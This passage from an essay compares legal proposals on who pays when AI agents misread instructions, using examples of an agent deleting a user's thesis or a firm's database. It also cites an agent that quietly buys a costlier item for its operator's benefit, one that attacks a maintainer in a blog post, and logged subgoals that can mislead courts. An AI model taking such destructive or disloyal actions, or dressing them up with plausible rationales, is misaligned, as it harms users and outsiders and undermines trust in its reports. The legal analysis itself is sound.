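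*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes letting courts use a list of factors to treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. Courts could then attribute that conduct to people or companies without making the AI a legal person. This approach might matter for the models that read "some" as "one" because that reading served their own goal. It would probably add little to a test of reasonable care when an agent simply misunderstood.

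### The controller as employer

*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) argues for strict liability. Employers are liable for their staff partly because they can supervise, train and insure, which the victim usually can't. Lior would hold an AI system's principal liable on the same basis.

The hard part is identifying the principal. Lior prefers to look for whoever was best able to monitor and guide the system, not just whoever sent it on the task. In one example, based on a real accident, a security robot patrolling a shopping centre runs over a small child. The shopping centre is the principal if it chose the route and could monitor the robot. If the designer already knew about the fault and had not updated the software, the designer and the shopping centre are both principals, and each is liable to the family for the full damages.

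Lior argues that an AI agent cannot go on a frolic. Employees may leave their work to pursue their private lives, but an AI system exists only to serve its principal, so the principal is responsible for everything it does. Its typical failing is "excessive loyalty", which leads it to take bizarre measures to complete a task. Lior cites someone who asked humanoid robots to touch their left ear with their right hand and found that most of them tried to move the hand through the head.

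That describes literal compliance better than Yao's categories do. But it doesn't settle who bears the loss when a user's own desktop is emptied, because Lior's model has a principal, an agent and a separate victim. The user bears the loss if the user was the principal, and the developer does if the developer had more control. Lior expected designers to be the principals at first and owners or operators to take over as AI became widespread. That forecast looks doubtful for agents that run on a developer's servers and change whenever the developer updates them. It also conflicts with the argument from ability, in which a better model gives the developer more responsibility.

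### Loyalty to the user

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares AI agents with the human agents of agency law, who must act within their authority and put the principal first. In its example, a person tells an agent to spend up to $100 on a delivery that must arrive by 10 a.m. The agent may reasonably choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service that has been unreliable. If the agent spends $150, it may have to pay the extra $50 itself. An AI agent can't pay, and the paper doesn't say who should pay instead. Its proposals are mainly about how companies should build agents.

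One useful proposal concerns loyalty. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy something for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, but buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed the instruction to the letter, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would be in breach of duty. The agent didn't misunderstand the instruction, and there is a strong case for making the company pay back at least the $25 difference.

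Riedl and Desai also want agents to disclose whom they represent, so that outsiders can decide whether to deal with them. If the Davos organisers had known they were negotiating with software whose owner was asleep, they might have asked him to confirm before counting on the money.

### The user's final responsibility

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) makes the proposal least favourable to users. It applies Promise Theory, which analyses systems of independent parts that can each make promises only about their own behaviour. On this view, whoever receives a service is responsible for deciding whether to rely on it, just as the catcher, not the thrower, decides whether to catch a ball.

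Burgess assigns responsibility by looking at what each part of an AI agent does. The language model only returns text. The program around it determines whether that text leads to action, so the agent's owner has to protect the user from harm and resolve any problems involving outsiders. The user has "the final responsibility for using the entire chain of service in the first ...". Accepting the terms and conditions makes the user responsible for safe use, except for serious bugs, although Burgess admits that people often accept them with only "half a thought".

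The owner's duty to shield the user is hard to reconcile with the user's final responsibility when an agent deletes everything on a desktop. Burgess does allow negligence to shift the blame. But the user's decision to use the service is the same whether the agent then asks a sensible question or deletes a thesis, so that decision can't determine who should pay for the deletion. A driver also chooses to drive, yet the manufacturer still pays if the brakes fail.

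### How the proposals compare

None of these writers sorts cases by how clear the instruction was, so the table applies their reasoning to three versions of one case, in which an agent permanently deletes its user's files. The instruction is clear if the user told the agent to delete those files, and unclear if the user told it to "clean up". It is evidently mistaken if the user told it to erase "the empty folder" and the only folder contained a thesis.

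| Proposal | Clear instruction | Unclear instruction | Evidently mistaken instruction | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao | Usually the user | Developer or deployer, if the agent didn't confirm | Developer or deployer, if the agent didn't confirm | The interaction log |
| Ayres and Balkin | User, unless the design was careless | Whoever was careless, possibly both | Developer, if a reasonable design would have caught the mistake | What reasonable care required of each side |
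| Lior | Whoever had most control | Whoever had most control | Whoever had most control | Who could supervise and direct the agent |
| Riedl and Desai | User | User, if the agent's reading was reasonable; otherwise unsettled | Unsettled | What the agent could reasonably understand, and whose interests it served |
| Burgess | User | User, unless the agent's owner was negligent | User, unless the agent's owner was negligent | What each party promised, including the terms of service |

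Wording the instruction better would make little difference to the result under Lior's rule or Burgess's. Lior's rule removes the need to decide what "clean up" means, but requires deciding who controlled the agent. That may be no easier when one company trained the model, another built the agent and an employer set the permissions.

### Careless users and small developers

Critics of developer liability worry that users will stop being careful if somebody else pays for their vague instructions. Most proposals address this by leaving careless users with part of the loss. Users also have their own reasons to be careful, since compensation rarely replaces a year's work. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for criminal law, under which users would be liable without proof of intent for commonly known risks, even if they gave the agent a lawful instruction. That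 rule is harsh unless the user could have done something about the risk. Most people know that agents sometimes delete things, but they can't tell from that which request will cause a deletion.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, according to Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. The case did not involve misread instructions, but the same defence would be even weaker for a developer whose agent acts before the user can check anything.

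Small developers have a better complaint. Suppose an agent causes one $500,000 loss a year for every 10,000 customers, or $50 per customer. A company with a million customers can expect about 100 such losses a year and cover them by raising its annual price by $50. A company with 1,000 customers has roughly a one-in-ten chance of a loss each year. If each customer pays $240 a year, one loss would be about twice the company's annual revenue.

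Insurance could turn this back into a cost of $50 per customer plus the insurer's expenses. Yao notes that insurers have begun selling cover for AI liability, and suggests they could charge less for agents with good safeguards. Insurance wouldn't help a volunteer who gives an agent away, because they can't raise the price to cover the premium. A negligence rule is easier on small developers because they pay damages only if they failed to take reasonable care, though they still have to pay for a defence. Lior accepts that strict liability may discourage some innovation, but thinks a weaker rule would give the industry too little reason to improve.

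### When the defendant holds the log

Yao's method depends on records that the developer or deployer usually controls. An injured user may not know what the log contains, and a company expecting to be sued has a reason to record as little as possible. Yao would treat missing or selectively kept logs as evidence of a defective design, and let courts assume the missing records would have hurt the company's case or make the company disprove the claim. The rule is sensible, but it can't recover the missing information. It also disadvantages home users who run open-source agents, since they control their own logs and may well have switched them off.

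A complete log can mislead too. Yao asks whether stated subgoals connect the user's goal to the harmful step, but a language model can state a plausible subgoal for almost any step. For example, "Remove unneeded files to tidy the workspace" would connect "clean up" to deleting a thesis. Courts would do better to rely on the events recorded in the log, such as which files the agent opened before it deleted them and whether it asked. Those entries would show that the agent had seen the thesis, which matters more than how it described its plan.

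### People who gave no instruction

Outsiders have the strongest claim to compensation, because they had no chance to word the request better and are harmed whether or not the user's instruction was clear. Examples include the maintainer attacked in a blog post and the car-rental firms that lost their bookings when an agent deleted PocketOS's database.

A rule based on carelessness may leave the rental firms with nothing. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. Stanciuc reports that the CLAIM Act, a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.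 A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. That bill would help the rental firms only if a court considered deleting a database with a stray access token to be hacking.

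The proposals conflict less if the law separates what outsiders receive from what the user and developer owe each other. Suppose an agent misreads its user's instruction and destroys $10,000 worth of a neighbour's files. Under Lior's rule, if both the developer and the user count as principals, the neighbour could collect the full amount from either without proving that anyone was careless. A court could then use Yao's questions to divide the loss between the developer and the user. If it assigned 30% to the user for switching off confirmations after a clear warning, a developer who had paid the neighbour in full could recover $3,000 from the user.

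The neighbour then doesn't have to wait while others argue about the meaning of "clean up". The arrangement still fails if nobody can pay, for instance because the user has no money and the agent was free software from an anonymous volunteer. Yao leaves such cases to compulsory insurance or a public compensation fund.
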